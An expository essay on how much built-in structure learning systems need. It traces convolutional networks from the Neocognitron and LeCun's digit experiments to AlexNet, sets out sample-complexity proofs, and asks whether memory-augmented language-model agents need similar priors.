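# Built-in structure versus scale: why vision needed convolutional networks, and whether agents with memory need something similar

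## What an inductive bias is, and what convolution builds in

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples, whereas in ordinary programming a person writes the rule. People who build learning programs have long argued over how much of the answer to put in beforehand, and both sides often cite computer vision. A plain neural network with enough units can represent practically any mapping from pictures to labels, yet object recognition became practical with convolutional networks, which have an assumption about pictures built in. The argument has since reached AI agents based on language models, which work on a task for days or weeks and need some way to remember what they did earlier. Some developers build elaborate memory systems for them, while others expect stronger models to manage with plain tools.

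Whether vision or agents with memory need built-in structure depends on how much data, computing and time are available. A plain network would be enough for vision with unlimited examples and computing, but both are always limited.

### Inductive bias

Examples alone never determine a rule. Infinitely many curves pass through any handful of points, so a learner that must predict the next point needs some reason other than fit to prefer one curve. In 1980 Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples, a definition that Gordon and desJardins quote and then broaden. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) uses the now standard term, inductive bias, and explains that a bias trades flexibility for lower sample complexity, the number of training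 examples a learner needs to reach a given error. If the bias does not match the problem, its constraints are too strong and performance suffers. Many researchers simply say "prior", after the prior distribution that plays this role in Bayesian statistics.

In a 2024 MIT lecture, Sara Beery used a toy problem to show the trade-off between data and built-in structure. The true function was a sloping line plus a sine term, with two adjustable numbers. A five-layer plain network fitted to one data point produced a flat line. Fitted to many points, it followed the curve closely where there was data but went badly wrong outside that range. A learner that had the correct formula and only had to find the two numbers also failed on a single point, but a few more gave it a good fit both inside and outside the range. A third learner, a plain network with sine functions inside it, produced periodic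 curves after a couple of points, wrong in detail but of roughly the right kind. More data and a better prior both shrink the set of candidate functions, so up to a point either can substitute for the other.

A prior can sit in a network's architecture, learning rule, starting weights or training data. The architecture determines which units connect to which and which weights must be equal. The learning rule can include a penalty on large weights, which makes training prefer solutions with small ones. The starting weights may be random or come from an earlier training run. Training data also constrains what a network learns, and Battaglia and colleagues include data augmentation (adding altered copies of the examples) and training curricula among such constraints.

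A designer can give a network the same knowledge by any of these routes. Suppose the designer knows that a cat shifted ten pixels to the left is still a cat. The designer can use the same weights at every position, penalise the network whenever its answers for the original and shifted pictures differ, start from the weights of a network that already handles shifts, or put shifted cats in the training set. A network that succeeds without convolution may therefore still have a prior about shifts from one of the other routes.

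### From a fully connected layer to a convolution

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and an offset, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, for example one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights and offsets. In a fully connected layer, each unit has a separate weight for every unit in the previous layer. An image enters a fully connected network as one long list of pixels, which doesn't record which pixels were neighbours in the grid. If someone scrambled the pixels of every picture in the same way, a fully connected network starting from random weights would learn just as well.

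Convolution restores the lost information through two constraints. Locality means that a unit takes input only from a small neighbourhood. Weight sharing means that the layer applies the same weights at every position. The *Dive into Deep Learning* chapter *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* applies both to a signal of eight numbers feeding eight units. A fully connected layer has a table of 8 × 8 = 64 weights, where W(i, k) is the weight from input k to unit i. With weight sharing, the weight depends only on the offset k − i, the distance and direction from unit to input. The offsets run from −7 to 7, so 15 distinct weights remain, each filling one diagonal of the table. Locality then allows only the offsets −1, 0 and 1, which leaves a template of three weights that the layer slides along the signal.

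Besides reducing the number of weights, weight sharing is the only way to make a linear layer equivariant to translation, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. A layer with shared weights is equivariant because it does the same thing at every position. To prove the converse, suppose the input to an equivariant linear layer is zero except for a 1 at position k. The output is then column k of the weight table W. If the 1 moves to position k + 1, the output is column k + 1. Equivariance requires the second output to be the first shifted by one step, so W(i + 1, k + 1) = W(i, k) for every i and k, which is weight sharing. The same argument covers images, with two indices in place of one. The proof assumes an infinite grid, and on real images equivariance fails near the edges.

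A small colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels, with three colour values each, gives an input of 3,072 numbers. An output of 32 × 32 positions with 16 channels, meaning 16 different feature detectors applied at every position, has 16,384 units. The counts exclude offsets and assume windows of 3 × 3 pixels, with zeros surrounding the picture so that border units have full windows too.

| Layer | Calculation | Distinct weights | Multiplications per image |
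|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3,072 × 16,384 | 50,331,648 | 50,331,648 |
| Locally connected (locality only) | 3 × 3 × 3 × 16,384 | 442,368 | 442,368 |
| Convolutional (locality and weight sharing) | 3 × 3 × 3 × 16 | 432 | 442,368 |

Locality divides the number of weights by about 114, and weight sharing divides it again by 1,024, the number of positions. The last column shows that locality also reduces the number of multiplications, while sharing leaves it unchanged. *Convolutional Networks*, by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, makes the same point. A layer can also share weights without being local, in which case it has 63 × 63 offsets times 3 × 16 pairs of channels, or 190,512 weights.

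A fully connected unit needs more weights as the picture grows, but the number of weights in a convolutional layer does not depend on the picture's size. According to the course notes in Stanford University's *Convolutional Neural Networks*, one fully connected unit needs 3,072 weights for a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels and 120,000 for one of 200 × 200. In an example from Goodfellow and colleagues, subtracting from each pixel its left-hand neighbour marks the vertical edges in a photograph 320 pixels wide and 280 high. A convolution does this with two weights, while a full table of weights would need more than eight billion entries, almost all of them zero.

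The example also shows that a fully connected network can represent every solution a convolutional network can, because a convolutional layer is a fully connected layer in which most weights are zero and the rest repeat. The two networks differ in how likely training is to find those solutions.

Most convolutional networks add pooling, which replaces a small patch of outputs with one number, usually the largest or the average. Pooling turns some of the equivariance into invariance. When an edge moves one pixel left, the convolution's response to it also moves one pixel left, but the pooled output often stays the same. This helps in detecting whether an object is present, but hurts when its exact position matters. Stacking layers lets each unit depend on more of the image. With 3 × 3 windows, a unit in the second layer depends on a 5 × 5 patch of pixels, and a unit deep in the network can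 depend on the whole image. Engineers commonly add a few fully connected layers near the end to turn the features into a label.

The assumptions built into convolution can be false. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that sharing weights across the whole image makes less sense when photographs are cropped to center each face, because the network needs to detect eyebrows at the top and chins at the bottom. Convolution also doesn't build in anything about rotation or changes of scale, so a network needs another way to handle them.

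Attention, the central operation of today's language models, takes a set of vectors, one for each fragment of text or, in a vision transformer, one for each patch of an image. The layer computes a query, a key and a value from each vector, using the same weight matrices at all positions. To update an item, it multiplies that item's query with every item's key, converts the scores into positive fractions that add up to one, and uses these fractions to average the values. Attention therefore keeps weight sharing but drops locality, because any item can draw on any other, by an amount that depends on what the two contain. Attention alone ignores the order of the items, since shuffling them only shuffles the outputs, so designers add information about position to each vector. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) formally classifies attention layers as graph neural networks,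 which pass information along the links of a graph. It also shows that a mask, a table of which items may draw on which, can impose a graph's structure on attention. A mask that allowed only near neighbours would restore locality.

### Two claims about vision

According to one common account, vision needed convolution because learning from scratch was not enough in practice, even with plenty of data. Lecture notes from Princeton University explain that a fully connected network must learn from scratch that nearby pixels are more related than distant ones. It also has no built-in way to recognise an object that appears in a new place, so it must learn that too from vast amounts of data. Beery warned students that for a complex function, the amount needed might exceed all the data on Earth. These arguments rest on plausibility and include no estimate of how many images would have been enough.

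A system can learn "from scratch" and still have built-in structure. Steven Byrnes (2022), in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch, meaning that these parts emit useless signals at first and become useful only through learning within a lifetime. Byrnes says this is not a blank slate, because the learning rules, the wiring plan and settings such as learning rates are innate.

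In the discussion under the post, a commenter objected that learning from scratch was computationally intractable and that learning anything worthwhile might require strong priors. Byrnes replied that a convolutional network with random starting weights had run fine on a laptop. The commenter weakened the claim from "intractable" to "practically infeasible" and argued that people had invented convolutional networks because fully connected ones, starting from random weights, classified images poorly and needed a locality constraint to learn in reasonable time. Byrnes did not dispute this history, but answered that both kinds of network learn from scratch, and that favouring learning from scratch is compatible with favouring carefully designed biases.

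Byrnes is right about the terminology. Both networks begin with random weights, and neither can tell a cat from a dog before training. Their priors differ in the architecture, so the first claim has to be that learning from scratch was not enough in practice with a weak prior but was enough with a stronger one. Part of the disagreement about brains remained. The commenter thought the genetic contribution could lie entirely in the learning rule and the architecture but doubted that it does, and mentioned that neurons in the visual cortex of animals with no visual experience already respond to edges of particular orientations. Byrnes asked whether this held without retinal waves, the spontaneous bursts of activity that cross the retina before the eyes work. The commenter answered that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex substantially. If the waves serve as practice images, some of the prior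 that evolution supplies is in the training data.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the study of learning by trial and reward), makes the rival claim in his short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation have beaten, by a large margin, methods built on human knowledge, because computing keeps getting cheaper. In his account, building in knowledge always helps in the short term, but later it plateaus and even gets in the way. He cites chess, where massive search defeated the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had worked on the game's special structure. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with learning by self-play added. He also cites speech recognition, where statistical methods overtook systems that encoded knowledge of words, phonemes and the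 vocal tract.

Vision is the essay's last case, and here the argument is less clear-cut than its reputation. Sutton writes that researchers have discarded the older methods, which searched for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed features known as SIFT, and that modern networks get much better results with "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances" built in. But Sutton later urges researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries, and to build in only the general methods that can discover such things. Convolution is a simple way to think about space, and translation is a symmetry, so the advice, taken literally, rules out the convolutional networks that Sutton cites as a success.

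The kinder reading is that the lesson is comparative. Convolution builds in far less than SIFT did, and "only" is the important word in the sentence. But the essay then implies, though Sutton does not say so, that convolution should also help for a while and then lose ground to something with even less built in. One can test this prediction by checking whether convolution's advantage shrinks as data and computing grow.

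Vision also differs from Sutton's cases in how it gets data. A Go program with more processors can generate more examples through self-play, but faster processors do not by themselves produce labelled photographs. Battaglia and colleagues say that structured methods mattered so much in earlier eras partly because data and computing were expensive, and that when both are abundant it is rational to give up sample efficiency for flexibility. They still favour combining structure with learning. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply to Sutton, the veteran roboticist Rodney Brooks argues for counting the total cost of a solution, and notes that every solution so far has required a great deal of human ingenuity somewhere. A 2026 post from a computer vision laboratory at Brown University sides with Sutton and says his lesson has been true in vision for some time.

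The two claims conflict less than their slogans suggest. The first is about what worked at the scale available at the time, and the second is about what happens as scale grows, so both could be true of the same network at different dates. They disagree about whether the advantage of built-in structure fades with scale.

### Agents with memory

A memory-augmented agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop and keeps information beyond one context window, which is the text the model can attend to at one time. On each turn, the model reads the text in its window and takes an action, such as opening a file or running a program, and the result is added to the text. A long job eventually produces more text than the window can hold.

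An agent can keep what it needs to remember in its context window, in an external store or in the model's weights. The model can attend directly to text in the window, but space is limited, so developers use compaction, in which the agent replaces a long history with a summary and loses whatever the summary omits. An external store is a file or database that the agent searches, copying what it finds back into the window. It may be a raw log, which is a complete, unedited record of the agent's history, or a designed memory, for which developers decide in advance what to extract and how to organise it. Changing the weights means training the model further on its own experience. This is one way to achieve continual learning, which means improving after deployment without losing earlier abilities, but catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases old skills, is a constant risk.

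Each arrangement carries a prior, just as a layer of a vision network does. A developer who makes the store a list of facts about the user assumes in advance that those facts will matter later and that the order and wording of the conversation will not. Keeping a raw log builds in much less, but the model then has to find what it needs in a growing amount of text. With compaction, the model chooses what to keep as it works, before it knows which details it will need later.

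## The historical record from the Neocognitron to ImageNet

Engineers had working convolutional networks for more than twenty years before they became the standard method for object recognition. In that time, several groups compared networks with and without convolution, mostly on small images of handwritten digits, and their results do not all agree.

### From the visual cortex to the Neocognitron

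Around 1960 the physiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Each cell responded only to a small region of the visual field, its receptive field, and many responded best to an edge or bar at one particular angle. Cells they called simple responded only when the edge was in an exact place, while complex cells responded to it anywhere within a somewhat larger region. Hubel and Wiesel proposed a hierarchy in which complex cells collect signals from simple cells, and later cells combine those into more complicated shapes. The idea of local connections also came from early machine learning. LeCun and Bengio, in *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, trace it to the Perceptron, a learning machine of about the same date.

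Kunihiko Fukushima, working at the laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built a network called the cognitron in 1975. It learned to recognise patterns, but it treated a familiar pattern in a new position as a different pattern. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, addressed this problem with a network modelled on Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy, though he knew that some experiments had already contradicted details of that hierarchy.

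The Neocognitron used locality, weight sharing and pooling nine years before the networks that made them famous. It processes a picture of 16 × 16 points through three modules, each with a layer of S-cells (after "simple") and a layer of C-cells (after "complex"). Each S-layer has 24 planes. Every S-cell in a plane takes input from a different 5 × 5 area but uses the same weights, so the plane detects one feature everywhere in the picture. In the first layer, 6,144 S-cells share 600 excitatory weights, and without sharing they would need 153,600. Each C-cell takes input from a small group of S-cells in one plane and responds strongly if at least one of them does, so a small shift of the feature hardly affects it.

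The training used no labels, unlike today's. For each picture, the program picked the S-cells with the largest output, at most one per plane, and strengthened each winner's connections to its active inputs. It then made the same change to every other cell in the winner's plane. Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses change together in this way.

In work published in 1980, Fukushima showed the neocognitron the digits 0 to 4, twenty times each, in random positions. Each digit then activated its own cell in the last layer, wherever it appeared and even if it was somewhat distorted. The network also learned to tell apart X, Y, T and Z, which share many of their strokes. With all ten digits, it worked only if he carefully tuned the settings and the order of presentation. He suspected that 24 planes per layer were too few, but his computer did not have enough memory to try more.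 He compared the network only with the cognitron, and tests on a few clean patterns are weak evidence of how it would handle real handwriting.

### Five networks on 480 pictures

The Neocognitron lacked a strong way to learn from labelled examples. Backpropagation, which became popular in 1986, provided one. It works out how a small change to each weight would alter the network's error, then adjusts all the weights to reduce that error. Researchers soon asked how to make networks trained this way generalise, that is, do well on examples outside the training set. In simulations on a toy problem about adjacent inputs, *Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1988) found that generalisation improved steadily as the units' receptive fields shrank.

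Yann LeCun studied the same question with images in a 1989 report, *Generalization and Network Design Strategies*. He drew twelve examples of each digit with a computer mouse and placed each drawing at four neighbouring horizontal positions, which gave 480 black-and-white pictures of 16 × 16 pixels. He trained five networks on 320 of the pictures and tested them on the other 160. The networks ranged from one with no built-in structure to one with convolution in two layers. In the table, a connection is one multiplication, and free weights are the numbers, including offsets, that training can set independently.

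| Network | Structure | Connections | Free weights | Correct on test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net-1 | No hidden layer, fully connected | 2,570 | 2,570 | 80.0% |
| Net-2 | One hidden layer of 12 units, fully connected | 3,214 | 3,214 | 87.0% |
| Net-3 | Two hidden layers, locality only | 1,226 | 1,226 | 88.5% |
| Net-4 | Two hidden layers, weight sharing in the first | 2,266 | 1,132 | 94.0% |
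| Net-5 | Two hidden layers, weight sharing in both | 5,194 | 1,060 | 98.4% |

All five networks got every training picture right, so they differed only in how they handled new ones. Locality removed more than 60% of the free weights between Net-2 and Net-3 and improved accuracy on new pictures by 1.5 percentage points. Weight sharing then removed only another 166 weights, and the error rate fell from 11.5% to 1.6%. LeCun took the results as support for a general rule that a network should have as few free weights as possible without being too weak for the task. But the number of free weights hardly changed when weight sharing was added, so it can't explain that drop in error, and the results support a narrower conclusion.

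A more likely reason is that weight sharing matched the way LeCun had made the pictures. He split the 480 pictures at random, so for nearly every test picture, the training set contained the same drawing shifted by a pixel or so. A network that treats a shifted drawing as the same drawing has a large advantage on that test. The comparison therefore shows clearly how much a correct prior helps when examples are scarce, but only on a problem where the pictures were made in a way that fit the prior.

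### Postal codes and bank cheques

By this time LeCun was at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where a group was trying to read handwritten postal codes. The group's earlier system used convolutions, but engineers had set their weights by hand, and only the later layers learned. In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) let training set all the weights. They trained the network on 7,291 digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York, and tested it on another 2,007. The network had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 free weights, and training took three days on a Sun workstation. It misread 5.0% of the test digits, slightly fewer than the earlier system.

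The group also tried fully connected networks, which generalised badly. It gave figures for one, with a single hidden layer of 40 units, which misread 8.1% of the test digits. That network had 10,690 free weights, nearly as many as the convolutional one, so the number of weights again doesn't explain the gap. But the convolutional network had three hidden layers and six times as many connections. The fully connected network also made more mistakes on the training digits (1.6% against 0.14%), so a larger one might have done better.

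In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) argued that any fully connected network strong enough for the task would have far too many parameters to generalise, but they gave no experiment to support this. Their new network added layers that average neighbouring outputs and reduced the number of free weights to 2,578. On handwritten digits alone, its error rate works out at about 4.6%, down from 5.0%. The reported rate was 3.4% because the test set now included 700 printed digits, all of which the network classified correctly.

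At the same conference, however, Gale Martin and James Pittman of the research consortium MCC in Austin, Texas, reported that built-in structure made little difference in their experiments. *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits* used 40,000 digits from bank cheques, several times what Bell Labs had, and trained networks on between 100 and 35,200 of them. It compared a fully connected network with 62,210 free weights, a locally connected one with 77,250 and a convolutional one with 4,857. Their performance differed only slightly, and mostly when there were few training examples. Results were similar with 8,600 handwritten capital letters. Shrinking a fully connected network from about 142,000 free weights to about 18,600 did not help either. A rule of thumb from learning theory implied that their largest network needed roughly a million examples, but about 5,000 were enough. Martin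 and Pittman advised developers to spend limited resources on a large, representative training set before experimenting with architectures.

This is the earliest good evidence that data can stand in for convolution, and it deserves more weight than it usually gets, but it has limits. Martin and Pittman first cropped each character and scaled it to a standard size, so, as they pointed out, a network had little use for knowledge about shifts. The software that cut the digits out of the cheques also made errors that damaged them, and a person reading the results got 3.4% wrong. The best networks got about 4% wrong, so there was little room for one design to beat another.

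The Bell Labs group later moved to MNIST, a bigger and cleaner benchmark with 60,000 training digits and 10,000 test digits of 28 × 28 pixels. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) used it to compare a range of methods for reading handwritten characters. The paper's convolutional network, LeNet-5, had about 60,000 free weights and misread 0.95% of the test digits. A fully connected network with a single hidden layer of 300 units misread 4.7%, and the best fully connected network, with hidden layers of 500 and 150 units and about 469,000 weights, misread 2.95%. Adding distorted copies of the training digits reduced the error to 0.8% for LeNet-5 and 2.45% for the best fully connected network, which still made about three times as many errors.

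With eight times the data of the postal-code study and much larger fully connected networks, the advantage of convolution grew from a factor of about 1.6 to about 3. This fits poorly with Martin and Pittman's result. The damaged digits are probably part of the explanation, since differences of two percentage points are hard to detect when the error floor is above three percent.

The company NCR began using LeNet in cheque-reading machines in 1996, and by one estimate these machines were reading about a tenth of all cheques in the United States by 2001. Most of the computer vision field did not adopt convolutional networks at the time.

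### Why hand-made features led in the 2000s

For most of the next decade, the usual system for recognising objects in photographs fed hand-designed features into a general-purpose classifier that learned from examples (LeCun, 2009, lecture slides). The best-known features were SIFT, which David Lowe introduced in 1999, and HOG, which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs developed in 2005 for finding people in photographs.

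HOG measures how strongly, and in which direction, the brightness changes at each pixel. It divides the picture into small cells, counts the directions within each cell in nine bins, and adjusts the counts for the contrast of the surrounding area. SIFT does something similar around distinctive points and describes the neighbourhood of each with 128 numbers. The classifier was usually a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them.

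These features have much in common with a convolutional network. HOG applies the same small, hand-designed filters at every position and pools the results over a neighbourhood, so it has locality, weight sharing and pooling. SIFT's descriptors work in much the same way. The rival approaches of the 2000s, hand-designed features and convolutional networks, therefore both built in locality and treated every position alike. They differed in whether people or training chose the filters. In *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision*, LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2010) still called the automatic learning of good features a major open question for machine learning.

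The scarcity of labelled photographs was one of several things that favoured hand-made filters. On Caltech-101, a popular benchmark with 101 categories, researchers usually trained on at most 30 pictures per category, or about 3,000 in all. A network that has to learn its filters needs more than that. SIFT and HOG needed no training examples for their features, because Lowe, Dalal and Triggs had designed them by hand.

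Neural networks were also slow to train, and most researchers found those with more than two or three layers too hard to train, except for convolutional networks. The processors of the time made large convolutional networks impractical. LeNet-5 took two to three days to train on images of 28 × 28 pixels. Support vector machines were more predictable, since their training problem has a single best solution. With distorted copies of the digits and a suitable measure of similarity, one version matched LeNet-5's 0.8% error on MNIST.

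Convolutional networks did win some contests in those years. In 2005, one with about 91,000 trainable weights beat support vector machines on NORB, a set of photographs of toys. But on ordinary photographs, with the datasets and computers most laboratories had, the built-in ability to detect the same edge at any position was not enough of an advantage, because the network still had to learn to detect edges in the first place.

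### A record without convolution

In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues at the Swiss AI institute IDSIA set a new record on MNIST with a plain fully connected network, described in *Deep, Big, Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*. The network had five hidden layers, of 2,500, 2,000, 1,500, 1,000 and 500 units, and about 12 million weights, some 200 times as many as LeNet-5. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, or 0.35%, compared with about 0.4% for the best earlier convolutional networks.

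The algorithm was ordinary backpropagation, but it now had more training examples and a faster machine. Before each pass through the training set, the program rotated, scaled and slanted the digits and bent their strokes in random smooth ways, so the network almost never trained on the same image twice. A graphics card (GPU), which does thousands of simple calculations at once, ran the training about forty times as fast as an ordinary processor. The largest network took about 115 hours to train, compared with more than six months on an ordinary processor.

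This shows that image recognition does not inherently require convolution. The Swiss group still put a strong prior into the training data by distorting the digits and keeping their labels. For handwriting, this method has an advantage over convolution, which builds in nothing about slant or bent strokes.

MNIST was also an easy place to try a plain network. The digits sit near the centre of the frame, and a unit connected to every pixel of a 28 × 28 picture needs only 784 weights. By 2012 the same institute had beaten the plain network's record, reaching an error of 0.23% with a committee of convolutional networks that were also trained on GPUs and distorted digits. With both kinds of network trained this way, convolution was ahead again, though by only about a dozen digits in ten thousand.

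### AlexNet

The ImageNet competition settled the matter for most of the field. Fei-Fei Li's group built ImageNet by collecting millions of pictures from the web and paying online workers to check the labels. The annual competition, which began in 2010, used a subset with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses.

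In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 15.3%. The runner-up, which combined classifiers built on hand-designed features, had 26.2%. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger part of ImageNet. A single network trained only on the competition's images had an error of about 18%, which would still have beaten the runner-up by about eight points.

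The network, now known as AlexNet, had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with about 60 million weights and 650,000 units. About 96% of the weights were in the fully connected layers, yet removing any one of the convolutional layers made the results worse. Training took five to six days on two gaming GPUs with three gigabytes of memory each.

Even 1.2 million pictures were too few for a network of that size. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton cut random patches out of each picture, mirrored them and varied their colours. They reported that without this the network overfitted badly, learning the training pictures at the expense of new ones. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer at each training step. Finally, they replaced each unit's older S-shaped response with one that turns negative numbers into zero, which made training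 several times faster.

Nobody entered a fully connected network of comparable size, because one would not have fit in memory. AlexNet's first layer takes in about 150,000 numbers and puts out about 290,000. With locality and weight sharing, it needs 34,848 weights, not counting offsets. Fully connected, that layer alone would need more than 40 billion weights, which would take up over 160 gigabytes at four bytes each, and the cards held three gigabytes. A fully connected network could have fit only if it were much narrower or used much smaller pictures. On the hardware of 2012, convolution made it possible to train a network this wide at all, apart from any effect on how many examples it needed.

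### What changed along with the architecture

Convolution alone does not explain AlexNet's breakthrough, because convolutional networks, including LeNet-5 in 1998, had existed since 1989. Between LeNet-5 and AlexNet, the number of training images grew twentyfold and the number of weights a thousandfold, GPUs replaced ordinary processors, and training methods improved.

In *Deep Neural Nets* (2022), Andrej Karpathy, who had led computer vision at Tesla, measured some of these changes. He rebuilt the 1989 postal-code network and trained it on shrunken MNIST digits, because the original data seem to be lost. Training took about 90 seconds on a laptop, down from three days. His copy misread 4.09% of the test digits, reasonably close to the original 5.0%. He then kept the network's layout and changed the training.

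The network's error was 4.09% with the 1989 methods. A modern loss function raised it slightly to 4.38%, and a modern optimizer then lowered it to 3.59%. Randomly shifting the training digits by up to one pixel and training for longer reduced it to 2.19%, and adding dropout and a newer activation function reduced it to 1.59%. With seven times as many training digits, the error was 2.74% using the 1989 methods and 1.25% using the modern ones. A tiny vision transformer of about the same size did not match the convolutional network.

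Better training alone removed about 60% of the mistakes but needed nearly four times the training time. In the original study, convolution had removed about 38% relative to the fully connected network. The two percentages come from different digits, so they can only be compared roughly, but they are of the same order, which makes it hard to read the historical record as an experiment. Karpathy's random shifts also helped a network that already had weight sharing. Equivariance in the early layers doesn't guarantee that the fully connected layers at the end will classify a digit the same way when it moves.

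The direct comparisons are consistent enough to say that convolution helped. Convolutional networks won clearly at Bell Labs in 1989 and on MNIST in 1998 and 2012, and they roughly tied on the bank cheques. They lost clearly only once, in 2010, to a network with 200 times as many weights, trained on a GPU with an endless supply of distorted digits. But all of these comparisons used handwritten characters, in small images where someone had already found and centred the object.

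The historical record has no such comparison for photographs. AlexNet and the runner-up differed in their features, classifiers, hardware and use of the data, so their results don't show whether convolution accounts for most of the eleven-point gap between them or only a modest part. Measuring its share takes experiments that hold the data and training fixed and remove only locality or weight sharing. Researchers ran those later, when they had enough computing power to train fully connected networks on small photographs.

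## What the proofs show about data needs

A mathematical proof can vary locality or weight sharing while holding everything else fixed, which few of the historical comparisons did. But the proof has to use an invented task, because nobody can write down exactly what makes a photograph show a cat.

These proofs give the number of training examples needed as a function of input size. If a network needs "of order d²" examples for an input of d numbers, doubling d roughly quadruples that number. The formula leaves out a constant multiplier, which can be large or small.

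### Why a proof has to include the training algorithm

A wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one, which makes the advantage of convolution hard to state. Most lower bounds in learning theory ignore how a learner chooses among the functions it can represent. But a training algorithm could in principle find the convolutional solution, and the fully connected network would then need no more data than the convolutional one. So no proof can show that fully connected networks need more examples regardless of how they are trained.

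Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient Than Fully-Connected Nets?*, concluded that a claim about sample efficiency has to cover both an architecture and its training algorithm. Such a claim is hard to prove because nobody has a good mathematical description of what training does inside a deep network. There are also infinitely many training algorithms, counting every learning-rate schedule and penalty strength, and a task that defeats one might be easy for another. They avoided both problems by finding a symmetry that most of the common algorithms share, so they didn't have to follow the training itself.

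### The rotation argument

A picture made of d numbers is a point in a space of d dimensions. Rotating that space makes each new number a mixture of all the old pixels, so a photograph comes out looking like static, not like the same photograph turned on its side. But the rotation preserves distances and angles, so two pictures that were similar before are equally similar afterwards.

Suppose an engineer trains a fully connected network on the original pictures and a copy on the rotated ones, applying the same rotation to the starting weights of every first-layer unit in the copy. Rotating both the input and a unit's weights leaves the unit's sum unchanged, so the two first layers pass on identical values and the two networks make identical errors.

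Gradient descent then changes each first-layer unit's weights by some combination of the training pictures. The second engineer's pictures are rotated, so the changes are rotated in the same way, and the second set of weights is still a rotated copy of the first after the step. The same is true after every later step, so the second trained network gives a rotated test picture the same answer that the first gives the original.

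This matters only if the second engineer's starting weights are as likely as the first's. They are if the weights are drawn independently from the same Gaussian distribution centred on zero, because the joint distribution is the same in every direction. A fully connected network trained this way therefore has the same expected accuracy on a task and on every rotated version of it. This holds for any depth or width, since only the first layer touches the input, and it still holds with momentum, a penalty on squared weights or a changing learning rate. The argument fails for a convolutional network, because rotating its table of weights removes the zeros and repeated values.

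The pixel grid is one of infinitely many coordinate systems, and this kind of training cannot favour it, so the learner in effect has to be able to learn every rotated version of the task. Andrew Ng used the same idea in 2004 to compare simpler learners.

Li and colleagues give a small example. Each input has d positions, all zero except one, which holds 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. Rotating all the inputs in the same way doesn't change the trained network's predictions, so its prediction for a test input can depend only on how strongly that input overlaps with each training input. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half the positions never had a nonzero value in training. A test input with its nonzero value in one of those positions has no overlap with any training input, whether the value is 1 or −1, so the prediction is a guess that is wrong half the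 time. The overall error is therefore at least 25%. For an input of 3,072 numbers, the size of a small colour picture, 1,535 examples would not be enough to get below 25%.

The same failure is visible in the weights. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to the value at its input position, so a weight whose input was zero in every training example keeps its random starting value. A convolutional network that applies a single shared weight at every position and sums the results can solve the task after one example, because that example sets the weight's sign for every position.

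### Comparing the energy of two halves

The main theorem uses a harder task. The input is 2d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label depends on which half has the larger sum of squares. Li and colleagues proved that any training method with the rotation symmetry needs on the order of d² examples to get below a certain fixed error, while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't grow with d.

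The d² comes from counting the rotated versions of the task. They include a family with one member for every rotation of a d-dimensional space, and specifying such a rotation takes d(d − 1)/2 numbers. The number of noticeably different versions therefore grows exponentially with d². Each label is a yes or a no, so n labels can single out one version among at most 2ⁿ, which means n must be at least of order d². The inputs don't help identify the version, because their Gaussian distribution is the same after any rotation. Choosing Gaussian inputs also solves the problem of infinitely many algorithms, because a single task is then hard for all of them.

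A variant of the theorem has no hidden constants. The network has to predict the sum of the squared inputs, each multiplied by its own unknown coefficient. For d = 3,072, any method with the rotation symmetry needs at least about 4.25 million examples to reduce the squared error to a tenth of what always answering zero would give, while a two-layer convolutional network needs at most 3,072. The rotated versions of this task include products of every pair of inputs, so they have several million unknown coefficients instead of 3,072.

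The convolutional side of these results deserves some suspicion because the designer chose pooling regions that match the task. A network that squares its inputs, pools them over each half and compares the two totals has only a few parameters to learn. The theorem shows that a large gap in data needs is possible when the built-in structure fits the task perfectly, but it doesn't measure how well convolution fits photographs.

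Many engineers train with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately. This breaks the rotation symmetry, since rotated weights would get different step sizes. Adam still preserves a weaker symmetry because it treats the input positions alike, so scrambling the pixels of every picture in the same way changes nothing. For this case, Li and colleagues use a texture task. Each input is a row of d pixels with two of them lit, either next to each other or with one dark pixel between them, and the network has to tell the two kinds apart. A fully connected network trained with Adam needs at least d/10 examples to keep the expected error below a quarter. With nine examples, a convolutional network has a 99% probability of making no errors.

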